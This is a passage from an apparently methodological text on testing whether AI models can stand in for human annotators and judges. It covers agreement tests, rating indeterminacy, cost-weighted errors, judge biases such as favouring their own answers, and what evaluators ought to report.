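3. Count how often the AI does at least as well as the annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the AI. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the AI's share exceeds the annotator's share minus an allowance, which reflects the lower cost of AI. The allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
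5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The AI passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that annotators A and B say "yes", C says "no", and the AI says "yes". When the AI and C are compared against A and B, the AI matches both and C matches neither, so the AI wins. When the AI and A are compared against B and C, each matches only B, so they tie. The AI ties with B in the same way. Calderon and colleagues prove more generally that, for categories, a judge that always gives the majority vote gets the highest possible score. The test is therefore well suited to finding a shared answer, but a model that never gave a minority view would pass it easily.

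Six models, including GPT-4o, were tested on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one version of the prompt. The results depended heavily on the question. For photographs of skin lesions, for example, the models passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about asymmetry and irregular borders.

This test requires the same annotators to label all the items, which is rare in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the AI's label. It measures agreement before and after the replacement using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows for missing labels. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by up to a tenth. If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so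 agreement may fall to 0.56. The AI passes if the loss stays within this margin in at least 95 per cent of repeated samples.

The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When the prompt told the models to reason step by step, they passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35 per cent. Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised this to 47 per cent. Some results for newer and older models alike were poor:

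| Dataset | Agreement among people | After replacing one person | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 0.72 | 0.77 to 0.79 | All 11 |
| Persuasion | 0.31 | 0.01 to 0.18 | None |
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.18 to 0.61 | None |

The loneliness data are the most striking, because people agreed about them almost perfectly. The failures there can't be due to an unclear concept.

One dataset of pictures had correct answers, which the average person gave 94 per cent of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when questions have correct answers, though only for one kind of task. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot detect errors that the AI shares with people. They recommend using it only when human agreement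 is at least 0.2, because even random answers can pass when agreement is below 0.1.

A model can also pass with the whole pool of annotators but fail with some groups of them. Four models passed overall on conversations that people had rated for safety, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

### When more than one rating is defensible

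Both tests take one answer per rater at face value. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that a forced choice can hide what a rater thinks. They would let raters select every answer they consider reasonable, and they call the selected answers a response set.

Suppose 20 per cent of raters think that a comment can only be called toxic, 30 per cent think that it can only be called not toxic, and 50 per cent think that either answer is reasonable. If the last group chooses "toxic" four times out of five when forced to choose, 60 per cent of all answers will be "toxic". If it chooses "toxic" one time in five, only 30 per cent will be. The majority changes although nobody's opinion of the comment has. Guerdan and colleagues write the process as

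forced answers = F × E × θ

Here θ is the share of raters who would settle on each response set after careful thought, E describes their errors, and F describes how they choose when more than one answer seems reasonable.

An evaluator who ignores F can select the wrong judge. In a hypothetical set of comments, either answer is reasonable for 40 per cent, and people forced to choose call 80 per cent of these toxic. Judge A calls all the ambiguous comments toxic and judges 80 per cent of the clear ones correctly. Judge B calls none of the ambiguous comments toxic and judges all the clear ones correctly. A agrees with people's forced answers 80 per cent of the time and B only 68 per cent. But B's answers are always reasonable, while A's are reasonable only 88 per cent of the time.

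In an experiment with five commercial models and a set of online comments, the judge selected by the usual method performed 34 per cent worse than the judge selected using response sets. The later version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine models and reports a loss of up to 31 per cent. Both figures are the largest losses rather than typical ones.

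The formula assumes that everybody makes slips and breaks ties in the same way. Response sets may also be unstable. In the experiments with an "unsure" option, students who said they were unsure whether something belonged to a category gave the same answer only about half the time when asked again. Evaluators should therefore collect some response sets twice from the same people.

Another approach keeps the yes-or-no answers but gives mistakes on contested items less weight. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, calculate the cost of a mistake from the votes:

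cost = |log [(yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1)]|

With ten votes, the penalty for a mistake is 2.40 when people are unanimous, 0.34 when they split six to four, and zero when they split evenly. The score is the total penalty for the model's mistakes divided by the penalty for getting every item wrong. Suppose people are unanimous on 50 of 100 items and split six to four on the other 50, and two models each make ten mistakes. A model that makes all ten on the split items scores 2.5 per cent, while one that makes all ten on the unanimous items scores 17.5 per cent.

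A simple classifier had an error rate of 5.3 per cent on a large collection of online comments, but its cost-weighted error was 1.8 per cent, so most of its mistakes were on comments people disagreed about. For photographs of turkeys that people had checked for injuries, the figures were 6.7 and 4.2 per cent. Using the same costs in training did not consistently help.

The method assumes that agreement is a sign of importance. If everyone shares a bias, it gives the largest penalty for correcting that bias. Kang and Mussmann also warn that a case may look ambiguous because it affects a group with few members among the annotators. An AI's own confidence is a poor substitute for human votes, since penalties based on the two had a correlation of only 0.09 for the comments and 0.25 for the turkeys.

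### Faults that an agreement rate hides

An agreement rate shows how often an AI judge makes mistakes, but not in which direction. Suppose people call 200 of 1,000 comments toxic, and two AI judges each disagree with them on 100 comments, so both have an agreement rate of 90 per cent. One judge misses 50 toxic comments and wrongly flags 50 others, so it also flags 200 in total. The other misses 100 and wrongly flags none, so it flags only 100, half as many as people do.

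When a judge compares answers, its mistakes can also lean in one direction, such as towards answers it wrote. This would matter to any developer who uses a model to grade its own answers, yet it might barely affect the overall score. Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs of answers, and 100 pairs include one it wrote. It agrees with people on 80 per cent of the other pairs, but always chooses its own answer, which people prefer half the time. Its overall agreement falls only from 80 to 77 per cent, while its own answers win every comparison instead of half.

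The length, style and order of the answers can influence AI judges. A developer can test for order effects by swapping the two answers and asking again. Repeating the same question is also useful, because AI judges are not always consistent. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) measured how much AI judges' ratings vary between runs. Averaging several runs reduces that variation, but it does not reduce a judge's preference for long answers or for its own.

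An AI's answers can also vary less than people's do. Calderon and colleagues note that researchers use AI models to simulate human subjects in cognitive science. If people split 70 to 30 on a question, a model that has learned this split exactly will reproduce it at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, 84 per cent of the simulated people will give the majority answer, and close to zero all of them will. The chance that a simulated person agrees with a real one rises from 58 to 64 and then to 70 per cent. An evaluator who chose the temperature with the highest agreement rate would therefore choose a simulated population with no variation.

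Describing each simulated person to the model does not necessarily solve this, because the model may give every member of a group the group's typical answer. The variation in a population has two parts:

total variance = variance between group averages + average variance within groups

Suppose two equally large groups have average ratings of 3 and 5 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5 within each group. The total variance is 3.25, with 1 from the difference between the groups and 2.25 from differences within them. If every simulated person gives their group's average rating, the variance falls to 1 and the groups no longer overlap. A researcher who used these answers to plan a survey would recruit less than a third of the people needed for a given margin of error.

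The results of Omar and colleagues suggest that this is a danger, though they don't measure it directly. In 49 of the 71 combinations that passed, replacing a person with an AI increased agreement. The AI may have been more accurate than the person, or it may have stayed closer to the majority on items with no correct answer. On an item that splits 70 to 30, replacing one of three people with a model that always gives the majority answer raises the average agreement between pairs from 58 to 66 per cent. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of their test that fails an AI if it raises agreement too much. However, their tests use only one AI answer per item, so they don't show how varied a simulated population would be.

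### What to report

A reader can interpret an agreement rate only if the evaluator reports how people answered as well as how the AI did. The following procedure covers most cases:

1. State whether the AI should find a correct answer, give the majority's answer or reproduce the range of answers. If there is a correct answer, check some items against evidence from outside the group of raters.
2. Report the number of raters per item and how the evaluator chose them. Three raters and about 100 items may be enough to test whether an AI can replace one rater, but three votes are far too few to estimate a split. An item that truly splits 70 to 30 will look unanimous to three raters 37 per cent of the time.
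3. Ask some raters, and the AI, the same questions again. Report how often each of them gives a different answer.
4. Give the agreement between people and the noise ceiling next to the AI's score, with margins of error for all three.
5. For an AI that should reproduce the range of answers, add a comparison of distributions, and compare the spread of its answers with the spread of people's.
6. Report the direction of the disagreements, and the results for each group of raters that is large enough.
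7. Show clear and contested items separately. Use some of the votes to sort the items and the rest to score the AI, since otherwise chance splits in the votes will affect both.

The last step can change the conclusion. Suppose people split 95 to 5 on half the items and 60 to 40 on the rest, and a model gives the majority answer on 90 per cent of the items in each half.

| Items | Agreement between two people | Ceiling | Model's agreement with a person |
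|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90.5% | 95% | 86% |
| Contested | 52% | 60% | 58% |
| All | 71.3% | 77.5% | 72% |

Overall, the model agrees with people slightly more often than they agree with one another, but only because it gives the majority answer on contested items, where either answer may be acceptable. It does worse than a person would on the clear items, where a different answer is most likely to be a mistake.
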